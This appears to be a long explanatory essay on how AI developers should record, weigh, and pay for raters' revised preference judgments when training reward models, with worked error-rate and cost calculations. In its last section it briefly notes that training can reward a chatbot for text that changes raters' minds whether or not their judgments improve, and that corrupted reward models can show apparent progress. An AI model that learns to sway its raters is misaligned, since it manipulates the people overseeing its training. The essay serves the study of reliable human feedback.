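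A person's considered judgment can conflict with their flourishing. A smoker may think hard about the risks and still decide to continue, which raises the question of how much a chatbot meant to support the smoker's health should respect that decision. Developers face a similar choice with labels. They can reward the answer that a well-informed rater prefers or the one they think would be better for users.

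OpenAI's distinction between a prediction and a decision could also apply to raters. A developer could save money by training an AI model to predict how raters would revise their labels, then using the predictions instead of asking the raters again. The predicted labels would not be the raters' considered judgments, because no rater would have reconsidered anything. The developer could still use the predictions to choose which comparisons to show raters a second time.

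## How should training data record a changed judgment?

A rater comparing two letters might pick the fierce one on Monday and the polite one on Thursday. Even if the developer thinks Thursday's judgment deserves more weight, it still has to decide what to store and what the reward model should learn. Keeping both answers lets the developer change the training method later, while overwriting Monday's answer erases the record that the rater switched.

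### Two judgments that conflict

Suppose a rater's first judgments are wrong 20% of the time, their considered judgments are wrong 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, so a mistake in the first judgment doesn't make a mistake in the second more likely. In 100 comparisons, only the considered judgment is right in 18 (0.20 × 0.90) and only the first is right in 8 (0.80 × 0.10). When the two conflict, the considered judgment is therefore right with probability 18/26, or 0.69. When they agree, both are right in 72 comparisons and wrong in 2, so the shared answer is right with probability 72/74, or 0.97.

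A developer can train on the conflict in at least five ways:

| Method | Label for the later answer | What it assumes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the first answer | 1 | The later judgment is right | Any sign that the rater wavered |
| Keep both with equal weight | 0.5 | Both judgments are equally reliable | Any improvement from the second look |
| Train on a probability | 0.69 | The developer knows the error rates | The difference between a weak preference and doubt about a strong one |
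| Weight by reliability | 1, with less influence | The reliability scores measure accuracy | Some minority views |
| Drop the comparison | None | Unstable comparisons teach little | Many close comparisons |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.69 fits best when the polite letter scores 0.81 more than the fierce one (the natural logarithm of 9/4). With a label of 1, no gap fits best, because widening it always lowers the penalty. Overwriting the first choice gives a rater who switched to the polite letter the same label of 1 as a rater who chose it twice.

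Weighting a label has a different effect from replacing it with a probability. If the two letters have equal scores, a label of 1 with a weight of 0.38 pushes the scores apart as hard as a label of 0.69 does. But the weighted label keeps widening the gap past 0.81, where the 0.69 label stops.

The better choice depends on why the rater switched. The 0.69 measures the developer's doubt about which judgment is right, but the rater's preference may still be strong. If the rater switched because the fierce letter's deadline has no legal basis, the polite letter may be much better, and a gap of 0.81 would understate the difference. If the rater is torn between firmness and tact, a small gap is about right.

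### When the rater can see the first answer

Independence is most plausible in blind re-rating, provided the rater has forgotten the first answer and the same thing doesn't mislead them twice. In prompted revision, the rater may keep a visible first answer even when it is wrong. Suppose this raises the number of comparisons in which both judgments are wrong from 2 to 6, while the overall error rates stay at 20% and 10%:

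| Per 100 comparisons | Independent | Influenced by the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 76 |
| Only the considered judgment right | 18 | 14 |
| Only the first judgment right | 8 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 6 |
| Probability that a switch is right | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Probability that a repeated answer is right | 0.97 | 0.93 |

A rater who can see their earlier answer and still changes it probably had a good reason, so the change is stronger evidence than it would be if the earlier answer were hidden. A repeated answer is weaker evidence when the rater could see the first one.

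Pressure to change answers makes a switch less likely to be right. Suppose the invitation to revise makes the rater switch 10% of the answers they would otherwise have kept. Most of those answers were right, so the probability that a switch is right falls from 0.69 to 0.54. In the retirement experiment's placebo prompts, students changed 1.9% of matching answers. At that rate, the probability falls only to 0.66.

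Researchers who label images have a correction for the pull of a displayed answer, which *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) calls the default effect. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) gives the formula:

corrected belief = (A − δ) / (1* − δ)

Here A is the share of people who accept the suggested label, δ is the share who would accept it if it were wrong, and 1* is the share who would accept it if it were certainly right. If δ is 40% and 1* is 100%, an acceptance rate of 70% supports a belief of only 0.5 that the label is right. To measure the bias, the study compared these answers with those from a slower task that showed no suggested label. A developer could similarly compare prompted revisions with blind re-ratings.

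People may be more likely to keep an existing answer when changing it takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures supposedly produced by an AI. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They made fewer corrections, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was similar, at 68% with this requirement and 66% without it. Likewise, if a revision form requires a reason for changing a label but not for keeping it, a rater may leave a label unchanged only to save effort.

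### Times and reasons

If the database stores the time of each judgment, training can give older ones less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) does this by multiplying a label's weight by a fixed factor for each step back in time. With a factor of 0.9 per day, Monday's choice would count 0.73 times as much as Thursday's, and the combined label for the polite letter would be 0.58. A factor of about 0.76 would raise the label to 0.69.

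This method suits preferences that drift while a developer is collecting data. But it favors newer labels regardless of how much thought went into them, so a hasty answer on Thursday would outweigh a careful one from Monday earlier that week. It would also discount old labels that nobody has reason to doubt.

Stored reasons can show whether the first answer was a slip. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four people to judge whether one statement followed from another in 500 pairs and to give a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same people judged all the reasons, including their own, without names attached. They upheld 88.6% of their own labels and reasons.

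According to the text in one pair, newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. A rater judged that this supported a price of up to $5, gave the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", and later rejected that reason. The label alone would not have revealed the misreading. Removing labels that raters had rejected in this way raised agreement between raters from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale like kappa's.

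Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. They found that for ambiguous pairs, the odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times higher, but the odds of people rejecting their own label were about a third lower. This suggests that rereading a reason exposes slips better than it settles close calls, though the evidence is tentative because there were only four people and the measure of ambiguity was based on the labels themselves. They recommend collecting repeated judgments, which can help separate a person's passing lapses from lasting habits.

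A developer should therefore store both answers, their times and any reasons. It should also record whether the rater could see the first answer and what new information they had. Without these two details, it can't tell whether the label for a switch should be nearer 0.54 or 0.78.

### Estimating which labels to trust

Recent training methods mostly measure uncertainty from several people's votes or from a model, and seldom from one rater's repeated answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on the share of people who chose each answer. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) weights each comparison by the confidence of the AI model that labelled it.

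Without repeated judgments, a developer has less information. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that a single either-or label is one draw from an underlying probability, and suggests replacing a label of 1 with a slightly lower number for extra caution. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) argues that, with a suitable scoring rule, single labels still lead a model to the right probabilities on average. These claims are compatible because a model can learn a probability from many similar comparisons, even though one comparison can't show it. But a reward model receives only the prompt and the answers as input, so if a rater's new label overwrites the old one, the model can't learn that the rater switched.

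*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a general form of the 9-to-4 calculation. Its method alternates between inferring the true preference for each comparison and estimating how often each rater departs from it. It then multiplies these rates together, which assumes that the raters' errors are independent. A developer could adapt this method by treating one rater's first and considered judgments as if they came from two raters with different error rates.

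The method also gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. But in the main version tested, an evenly split comparison has a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous one has 0.88, so disagreement reduces a comparison's influence by less than half.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. On a benchmark of hard prompts, a Llama chatbot's win rate was 43.7% with ordinary pooled labels, 45.2% with the least confident labels removed, and 46.6% with the new method. But a Qwen chatbot's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method also discarded 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary pooling, so the gain for Llama didn't come from weighting alone.

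Reliability here means agreement with an inferred consensus, so a rater who always cares more about tact than other raters do could look unreliable. Even their considered judgments would then count for less.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the chance that each label is the reverse of what the rater intended, using features such as the length of the answers. A label's influence falls to zero when this chance reaches 50%. Above 50%, training starts to favour the answer the rater rejected, although nobody has asked the rater again. A record of real revisions would let a developer check whether raters would change the labels this method reverses.

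### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu tested how much wrong labels matter by training two reward models on 160,800 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped in 0% to 50% of them. The models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Wu tested both on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

One measure was the margin, the average amount by which a model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. Wu estimated that swapping 16.3% of labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and that swapping 32.6% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer scored higher, fell much more slowly. With 10% of labels swapped, it fell by only 0.9 points. The smaller model's preference had changed in 11% of the test comparisons, but most of the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled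 out.

A model trained on noisier labels should make less confident predictions, so a smaller margin is not necessarily a fault. But Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. As the share of swapped labels rose, the model trained on unswapped labels scored the picks lower. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, the picks were no better than random. The corrupted models' own scores still rose as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

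Other research also suggests that accuracy is a poor indicator of bad labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered a reward model's average benchmark accuracy only from 84.3% to 75.7%. Some arbitrary labels are right by chance, so this is milder than flipping half of the labels. The resulting chatbot's performance may fall more than the accuracy figures suggest. Xu and colleagues cite research in which a 10% increase in flipped labels could reduce a chatbot's performance by 30%.

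The damage in Wu's experiment also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins, both models lost nearly all of their signal. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins left the signal mostly intact. The smaller model's preferred response changed on 40% of test comparisons after the first swap and 23% after the second. The result is surprising because, under the Bradley-Terry model, a wrong label causes the largest single correction when the comparison is clear. Wu argues that reward models learn most from close comparisons.

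Raters also change their answers most often on close comparisons, so a rule for handling revisions mainly affects the labels that mattered most in this experiment. Wu's test was harsher than an ordinary revision policy because it reversed all of the closest comparisons. In the 9-to-4 example, overwriting leaves 8 of the 26 conflicting labels wrong, while keeping the first answers leaves 18 wrong. The danger is greater when raters switch because of pressure or a misleading critique. Developers could easily miss the harm if they checked only overall accuracy, so they should also check which individual verdicts have changed.

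These percentages may not apply to commercial reward models, which are usually much larger and may tolerate more errors. Wu also estimates that 10% to 15% of the original labels were already noise, so the total error rates were higher than the share of swapped labels.

### Reopening only some comparisons

Letting raters revise their judgments can make labels more accurate and still bias the dataset. Suppose a rater compares a confident answer with a cautious one 100 times, and really prefers each kind in 50 of the comparisons. The rater's first judgments are wrong 20% of the time, but equally often in each direction, so each kind of answer is still labeled as preferred 50 times.

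Now suppose the developer's reward model favours confident answers, and the developer reopens only the 50 comparisons in which the rater chose the cautious answer. The rater's second judgments are wrong 10% of the time and replace the first ones. The rater switches 13 labels, correcting 9 mistakes and making 4 new ones. The number of wrong labels falls from 20 to 15, but confident answers now win by 63 to 37. Fourteen of the 15 wrong labels favour confident answers, so the next reward model will probably favour them even more.

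*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of classifying speakers from their words, faced a related problem. It compared existing labels with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers and selected extra examples where the two differed for people to label again. The paper acknowledges that this may be circular, because it later tested Claude on the same examples. The main labellers could not see Claude's answers during their initial labelling, so the answers could not influence each judgment, but they still affected which judgments people reconsidered. In the example above, the bias would arise even if the rater never saw the reward model's scores.

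Probabilities can correct this bias. In the example, the developer would give each label that nobody reopened a probability of 0.80, each switched label 0.69 and each confirmed label 0.97. These add up to 50 expected wins for each kind of answer. The correction works only if the error rates are right for these comparisons, so the developer should also reopen a random sample to estimate those rates.

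### Dropping unstable comparisons

In the 9-to-4 example, dropping every conflict would leave 74 comparisons, 97% of them correctly labeled. But it would also discard the 18 corrections that justified the second look.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made a broader cut, dropping every slight preference. After quality checks, that left 291 of the 673 judgments that favoured one answer. The paper's test-retest figures imply error rates of 29% for slight preferences and 15% for strong ones. At those rates, a slight preference would carry about a third as much information as a strong one by a standard measure, so the 382 discarded judgments would together have added more than 40% to the information in the 291 that were kept.

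The study also tested its reward model only on strong preferences, so its reported accuracy doesn't show how well the model handles close calls. Close calls are common, for example when a remembered detail makes an answer slightly more useful but also slightly intrusive.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting responses when the rater has no real preference, as with the erratic scores for a greeting. For constructed preferences, they recommend improving the question and interpreting the answers cautiously. If a rater wavers over whether a neutral reply about Kanye West is balanced or evasive, the developer could ask about balance and evasiveness separately. Dropping the comparison would hide a conflict between two things the rater values.

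## When is a second look worth its cost?

A second look can improve a label and still waste money, because the rater could have judged a new comparison instead. Which option is better depends mostly on how many mistakes the second look removes.

### What a second look costs

Raters' time is usually the largest cost. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that each comparison for a set of reward models from the company Skywork AI took a rater 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. The raters completed 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for nine months. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) give a higher estimate in *Human or Synthetic?*, about $1.30 per sample. They divided an earlier project's bill for crowdworkers, at least $60,000, by the number of samples it produced.

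A rater who returns after three days has to read both answers again, so blind re-rating takes about as long as a first look. An immediate second look is quicker because the rater still remembers the text. Prompted revision can take longer than a first look because the rater sees four answers when two comparisons conflict.

The developer also has to get the same person back. Only about 40% of the students in the retirement experiment returned for the second session. To invite a rater back, the developer must keep a record of who judged what, for months if the rater is waiting for an outcome. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes using random study identifiers in released data to keep each participant's judgments together without revealing how to contact that person. Someone still has to hold the key that links the identifiers to people until the last second look is finished.

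### The break-even point

Suppose raters who never made mistakes would choose the polite letter in 60% of comparisons like this one, a lead of 20 percentage points. If raters have a 20% chance of recording the opposite of what they prefer, the polite letter wins only 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), a lead of 12 points. An error rate of e shrinks any lead by a factor of 1 − 2e. A developer needs four times as many labels to detect a lead half as large, so when two answers are close:

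value of a label ≈ (1 − 2e)² of an error-free label

Test-retest agreement of 68% implies an error rate of 20%. At that rate, each label is worth 0.36 of an error-free one, so a thousand single looks are worth about 360 error-free labels. Under the same assumptions, a label's value equals twice the agreement rate minus one (2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36), so a developer can calculate it directly from repeated judgments.

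Now suppose the rater looks at every comparison twice, and a third time if the first two answers differ. They differ 32% of the time, so each comparison takes 2.32 looks on average. The final label is wrong if the first two looks are both wrong (4%) or if they differ and the third is wrong (0.32 × 0.20 = 6.4%), for a total of 10.4%. But a thousand looks now cover only 431 comparisons, equivalent to about 270 error-free labels. If a second look is another draw from the same noisy process, labeling new comparisons is a better use of the rater's time.

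Revision can do better if it removes mistakes that a fresh label would repeat. If it cuts the error rate from 20% to 10%, each label is worth 0.64 instead of 0.36, so revision is worthwhile if the two looks together cost less than 1.78 times as much as one (0.64 / 0.36).

| Error rate of first looks | Value of 1,000 single looks | Value of 1,000 looks with two or three per comparison | Break-even total cost if revision halves the error rate |
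|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 640 | 409 | 1.27 looks |
| 20% | 360 | 270 | 1.78 looks |
| 30% | 160 | 133 | 3.06 looks |
| 40% | 40 | 35 | 9.00 looks |

If the two looks together can cost at most 1.78 times as much as the first, the revision can cost at most 0.78 of a first look. A revision that costs as much as the first look has to cut the error rate from 20% to 7.6% to break even. The more successful second looks in earlier experiments gained about five right answers per 100. That gain would lower the error rate to 15%, so the revision would have to cost less than 0.36 of a first look to be worthwhile.

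The break-even point therefore depends heavily on how noisy the labels are, which seems to vary widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used software to flag suspicious labels, and flagged 3.6% of them in HelpSteer and 39% in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. A flag does not prove that a label is wrong, but if these were the true error rates, a revision that removed every mistake would be worth 0.16 of a look in HelpSteer and almost 20 looks in HH-RLHF.

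These calculations assume that errors are independent, that every comparison matters equally and that the answers are close. A wrong label does more damage when raters clearly favour one answer. If raters would choose one letter 95% of the time without errors, but misrecorded 20% of their choices, two or three looks per comparison would beat single looks by 104 to 97. This seldom matters in practice, because raters make fewer mistakes when the choice is that clear.

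### When new comparisons are expensive

The calculation so far also assumes that the only cost of a new comparison is the rater's look at it. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) separates the cost of obtaining an item from the cost of labelling it. In AI training, the item is a prompt with two answers.

At a 20% error rate, the two-or-three-look method breaks even with single looks if producing an item takes 0.78 times as long as one look, even though the extra looks are only redraws. If producing an item takes longer than that, the two-or-three-look method is more efficient. Raters at Meta wrote their own prompts, which could easily take that long. If a developer takes prompts from a chatbot's existing conversations, producing an item takes almost no time, and single looks are more efficient.

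Sheng and colleagues simulated labeling by workers who were right only 60% of the time, where each item cost three times as much as a label. Collecting five labels per item produced better models than collecting one on 11 of 12 datasets, and tied on the other.

AI labels are another alternative to second looks. Banerjee and colleagues used AI to produce entire comparisons, both the conversations and the verdicts, for 1 to 2 cents each. They trained three small chatbots on human or AI data and had another AI model judge the results. At every budget where they tested both, up to $1,000, the AI data did as well or better. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three chatbots beat the best results from AI data on helpfulness, but none did on summarising. An AI judge may favour chatbots trained on AI preferences, though in a small sample this judge agreed with two people about as often as they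 agreed with each other. A developer with a small budget should probably save human judgment for comparisons that AI models get wrong.

### Research on relabelling

Most research on repeated labels uses simpler tasks than judging a chatbot's answers, and the second label usually comes from a different person. But it still compares collecting more labels with collecting better ones.

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) simulated the two-or-three-look method in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* and found that relabelling helped most when the budget was small, the workers were moderately accurate and the model was flexible enough to fit the noise in its training data. In one simulation, with workers who were right 75% of the time, relabelling did better than single labelling until the budget reached about 60,000 labels. With workers who were right 55% of the time, single labelling overtook it at about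 4,000.

The break-even formula doesn't predict relabelling's early lead, because it assumes a model averages out errors across similar comparisons. A flexible model with little data may memorise each error instead. Reward models are very flexible, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* warns that they tend to memorise mistaken patterns. But large developers have large budgets. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons are far beyond both crossover points, although those points came from small decision trees and are weak evidence of where the crossover would be for a reward model.

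*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared three ways to use 12,000 labels on language tasks. The first labeled 12,000 items once, and the second labeled 4,000 items three times. The third labeled 10,000 items once, trained a model, and then collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 items that were hardest for the model to fit.

| Use of 12,000 labels | Detecting offensive language | Judging whether one statement follows from another |
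|---|---|---|
| 12,000 items once | 81.5% | 58.7% |
| 4,000 items three times | 80.4% | 56.9% |
| 10,000 items once, 1,000 of them relabelled | 81.6% | 59.1% |

These are average accuracies over three models. Labelling everything three times consistently gave the worst results. Targeted relabelling did slightly better than single labels, but a method that corrected for noise without collecting any second labels did slightly better still on both tasks.

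*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) also favours labelling many items once, provided the workers are good enough. Its method estimates each worker's reliability by comparing that worker's labels with a model's predictions, so it requires a record of who gave each label but no repeated labels. *ActiveLab* (2023), which lets software choose between relabelling an old item and labelling a new one, found relabelling vital when more than 20% of labels were wrong. The error rate among raters of AI answers may be close to that level.

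More data does not always help. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons from public datasets barely improved their reward model.

### Errors that more looks can't remove

Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that real workers' errors are often correlated, but their simulations left this out. In AI training, correlated errors could completely change when a second look is worth its cost.

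Suppose one letter cites a law that doesn't exist, and raters find it so impressive that they choose it 60% of the time. The formula gives each label a value of 0.04, the same as for an error rate of 40%, but most of the labels favor the wrong letter. Another hundred thousand first looks would only reinforce the reward model's preference for invented laws. Taking two or three looks per comparison would raise the error rate from 60% to 65%.

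If raters learn during a second look that the law is invented, and this cuts their error rate to 30%, the second look achieves what no number of first looks could. The break-even cost then no longer applies. This is the strongest economic case for revision, and it depends on giving raters new information.

Test-retest agreement doesn't show whether raters are wrong more often than right, because raters who are wrong 60% of the time agree with themselves as often as raters who are wrong 40% of the time. A developer can find such errors only by checking some labels against facts or expert judgment.

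### Which comparisons to reopen

Slight preferences are an obvious target for a second look because raters change them more often than strong ones. Suppose a second look halves the error rate for both. At the repeat rates in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, reopening a slight preference then adds 91% as much information as an average new comparison, and reopening a strong one adds 66%. Even for slight preferences, a second look is worthwhile only if it costs at least 9% less than a new comparison.

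The developer could also choose its new comparisons more carefully. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are the most informative pairs to ask raters about. If a developer already selects such pairs, its new comparisons are more informative than average, so second looks have to improve labels more to be worth choosing over them.

Cycles are a better sign of error. At a 20% error rate, the labels in a cycle are twice as likely as average to be mistakes. When a developer already has all three judgments, finding the cycle takes no extra labeling.

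Disagreement with a model can also help locate mistakes. Sheng and colleagues found that the best approach for choosing which items to relabel combined the model's uncertainty with the uncertainty in the existing labels. In simulations where workers were right 60% of the time, this averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% when every item received the same number of labels. Choosing the items with the most mixed labels worked badly in the long run, because the software kept buying labels for a few contested items and never returned to those where the first few workers had all made the same mistake.

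The formula counts every comparison equally, but a wrong label about chest pain can do far more harm than a wrong label about a joke. If one prompt in 100 concerns a medical emergency, giving all of those comparisons a second look increases the number of looks by only 1%.

Lin and colleagues point out that evaluation sets also deserve more care than training data. If 20% of the labels in a test are wrong at random, a reward model that is right 90% of the time will score 74%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 68%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. If raters tend to make the same errors, a model that has learned those errors can even outscore a more accurate one. Banerjee and colleagues tested each chatbot on 2,048 examples. At $1.30 per example, a second look at a set of that size would cost less than $2,700, and the developer could use the improved labels in every later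 test.

Finally, a developer can test whether second looks are worthwhile by repeating a small random sample of comparisons. With 1,000 repeated comparisons, a developer can measure 68% agreement to within about 3 points, so the value of a label would lie between about 0.30 and 0.42. In a project with 100,000 comparisons, that adds 1% to the number of looks. The sample has to be random because comparisons that software flags as suspicious will make the labels look worse than they are.

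Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building repeats into datasets, by showing identical items in different sessions and by rewording equivalent items. Repeats measure how much raters waver, but the developer also needs an expert to check part of the sample for shared mistakes. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) studies a similar budget problem, in which a few cases get both a cheap preference label and a costly true answer, and many others get only the preference label.

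### Can a few human labels replace many?

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft provide evidence for targeting in *RLTHF*. They had GPT-4o label every comparison and trained a reward model on the labels. They then looked for comparisons where the reward model disagreed with GPT-4o's label or barely agreed with it. They replaced GPT-4o's labels with human ones on a selection of these, then trained a new reward model and repeated the process.

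On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate. With human labels on 6% of the comparisons, the reward model reached 89.6%. On a set of summaries, human labels on 7% of the comparisons raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. It also mattered which comparisons humans labeled. On HH-RLHF, an AI judge preferred a chatbot trained with the targeted labels to its earlier version 58.1% of the time, compared with 52.5% when the same number of human labels went to random comparisons and 55.7% when humans labeled every comparison.

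Banerjee and colleagues found that mixing human and AI data was generally no better than using the better source alone. This seems to conflict with the RLTHF result, but they combined two separate datasets, whereas RLTHF used human labels to correct the AI's likely mistakes. RLTHF also repeated each human label four times in training and left out many doubtful AI labels. Without those two steps, the human labels barely helped.

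RLTHF doesn't test revision, because no rater in the experiment judged anything twice. The "human" labels came from existing datasets. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on those labels, reversed every label that didn't match its predictions (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summaries), and used the reversed labels as the correct answers. This probably made the human judgments easier for another reward model to learn, so a developer working with real raters might need more than 6% or 7%. The experiment supports choosing carefully where human effort goes, but a developer would still have to find out whether the original rater, a different rater or an expert should provide the second judgment.

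### Delay while the chatbot changes

Waiting for raters to revise their judgments matters little if a developer collects all its comparisons before training starts. It matters more in what *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls online RLHF, where the developer keeps collecting preferences during training.

Suppose a comparison loses 10% of its value each week because the chatbot writes fewer answers of that kind. A revised label with a 10% error rate is worth 0.64 immediately but 0.52 after two weeks. The two-week delay therefore lowers the break-even cost of a second look from 78% to 44% of the cost of a first look.

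The developer can avoid delaying training by using the first judgments now and adding the revisions to the next round. Very frequent rounds may not be worthwhile. Xu and colleagues found that collecting human labels in several batches improved accuracy by up to 4.2% over collecting them all at once, but they saw no significant benefit from making the batches even smaller. They recommend about two batches, since each one requires more computing time and another wait for raters.

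Some revisions stay useful for much longer. If a rater learns that a deadline in a chatbot's letter has no basis in tenancy law, the corrected label can still help test the chatbot a year later, even if the chatbot no longer writes letters like that one.

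## How can revision be gamed, and what limits it?

Raters may want to finish quickly, and developers may want labels that suit their plans, whereas the cost calculations assume that everyone wants accurate labels. Training can also reward a chatbot for text that changes raters' minds, whether or not their judgments improve.

### Raters who copy the check answer

Suppose a rater must choose which of two letters describes tenancy law correctly. The rater will be right 80% of the time by reading carefully and 50% by clicking at random. The rater then sees a reference answer, based on other raters' votes, that is right 85% of the time, and is allowed to switch to it.

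When a careful rater disagrees with the reference, the reference is right about 59% of the time (0.17/0.29, if the errors are independent). A rater who wants to be right should therefore always follow it, and will end up right 85% of the time with or without reading the letters. The rater's average earnings depend on what the developer pays for:

| Payment | Careful first look | Random click, then copy |
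|---|---|---|
| $1 for a right final answer | 85¢ | 85¢ |
| $1 for a right first answer | 80¢ | 50¢ |
| 50¢ for each | 82.5¢ | 67.5¢ |

If a developer pays only for the final answer, raters can copy the reference and have no reason to read anything else. Ten raters who did this would appear to agree, but their labels would add no information beyond the reference. Paying only for the first answer gives raters a reason to read, but no reason to reconsider. Paying for both is better, but raters will still follow the reference whenever they disagree with it.

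To make raters rely more on their own judgment, the developer could pay 60 cents for a right answer the rater never changed and 40 cents for one the rater switched to. Raters would then earn more on average by switching only if they were more than 60% sure that the reference was right.

But this gives raters a reason to lie about their first judgment. Suppose a rater is 54% sure that letter A is correct but thinks there is a 60% chance that the reference, which is based on other people's votes, will be B. Seeing a reference of B would make the rater 70% sure of B, and seeing a reference of A would make them 90% sure of A. The rater will follow the reference either way, so their first answer only affects whether they have to switch. Starting with A, the honest answer, earns 38.4 cents on average, while starting with B earns 39.6 cents because B is more likely to match the reference.

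### Shah and Zhou's payment rule

In *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again*, Shah and Zhou (2016) looked for a rule that would reward honesty at both stages, so that workers wouldn't answer randomly in the first or simply copy in the second.

The peer reviews of *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again* from ICML, the machine learning conference that published it, describe how the paper's rule works. Workers first answer every question. When an answer differs from the reference answer, the worker sees the reference and may switch. Pay depends only on check questions, which are hidden at random among the others and whose answers the developer already knows.

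Shah and Zhou proved that no payment rule can guarantee honesty at both stages if workers are supposed to switch only when their confidence in the reference exceeds some threshold above 50%. They therefore aimed only for honest first answers from sufficiently confident workers. Infinitely many rules achieve this, so they added a "no free lunch" condition, under which someone who answers arbitrarily and then changes every answer to match the reference earns nothing. Only one rule meets this condition while requiring as little confidence as possible from workers.

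A related rule in *Double or Nothing* (2014) shows how payments can discourage guessing. Workers may skip questions they are unsure about, and the slides for *Double or Nothing* give this formula:

payment = κ × (1/T)^C if no check answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise

Here κ is a base payment, C is the number of check questions answered correctly, and T is how confident a worker should be before answering. Suppose κ is 10 cents, T is 60% and there are five check questions. Five right answers pay $1.29, and four right answers with one skip pay 77 cents. A worker who has four right and is 90% sure of the fifth should answer it, because answering would pay $1.16 on average. At 50% confidence, answering would pay only 64 cents on average, so the worker should skip.

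Such rules can be harsh on honest raters. Someone who is right 80% of the time and answers all five check questions will earn nothing about two times in three. The rules also need questions with known answers. A developer can write check questions about tenancy law, but not about which of two polite letters sounds warmer. If the developer used the majority's preference as the known answer, it would be paying raters with unusual tastes to misreport their preferences.

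Shah and Zhou's evidence was also limited to simulations. They assumed that workers make fewer errors on a second look, then showed that the resulting labels train more accurate models. In one comparison, five simulated workers who could correct themselves did better than nine who could not. An ICML reviewer objected that the simulations never used the payment rule. The results show that fewer errors would be valuable, but not that the rule would make real workers more honest or accurate.

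In *Millionaire*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) tested a different rule on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. Workers could click for a hint when they were unsure, but were then paid less for a right answer. The penalty was meant to stop good workers from relying on hints and to help identify the workers who didn't need them. Han and colleagues report that the method collected plenty of high-quality labels at low cost in three real tasks. But the same penalty could do harm in AI training. A rater who loses money by checking whether a legal deadline is real will check less often, even though such checks are the most useful thing a second look can offer.

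### What workers did with flat pay

Developers may not need an elaborate payment rule to make revision useful. Kobayashi and colleagues paid online workers a fixed sum of about $1 to identify birds or painters from pictures and then reconsider their answers. Reconsidering alone didn't make the workers more accurate, but seeing the correct answers or those of good workers did.

In the painting task, 89 of the workers in the analysis saw random answers as their reference. They had scored about 36% on an earlier four-option test, so copying the random answers would have lowered their accuracy towards 25%. Their accuracy didn't change between the two stages, which suggests that few of them copied blindly. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that some workers who saw correct answers may simply have adopted them every time. Copying from a good reference looks the same as learning from it, so a developer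 needs to include some bad references to tell the two apart.

Flat pay also avoids the problems of tying pay to whether raters change their labels. Suppose a developer adds 5 cents for every label a rater corrects. A rater could deliberately get 20 of 100 comparisons wrong, correct them all later and earn an extra dollar. The final labels would be fine, but the developer would conclude that second looks catch many mistakes and might pay for far more second looks. A bonus for unchanged labels would discourage honest corrections.

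Under flat pay, careless work earns as much as careful work. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* tested several standard remedies on people drawing boxes around objects in images. The only one that helped was regularly showing workers their accuracy on check questions. With further refinements, this method raised accuracy by 7% over the baseline.

### Sabotage and AI help

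Some raters don't respond to payment rules the way economists assume. One contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they tried to sabotage the training by choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Check questions would expose someone who always picks the worse answer, but blind re-rating would not, because that person would make the same choice each time.

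Raters can also have an AI model do the second review for them. The developer would then record the model's opinion as a person's considered judgment, and might give it extra weight. One contractor told Cox that they see other people using AI "all the time".

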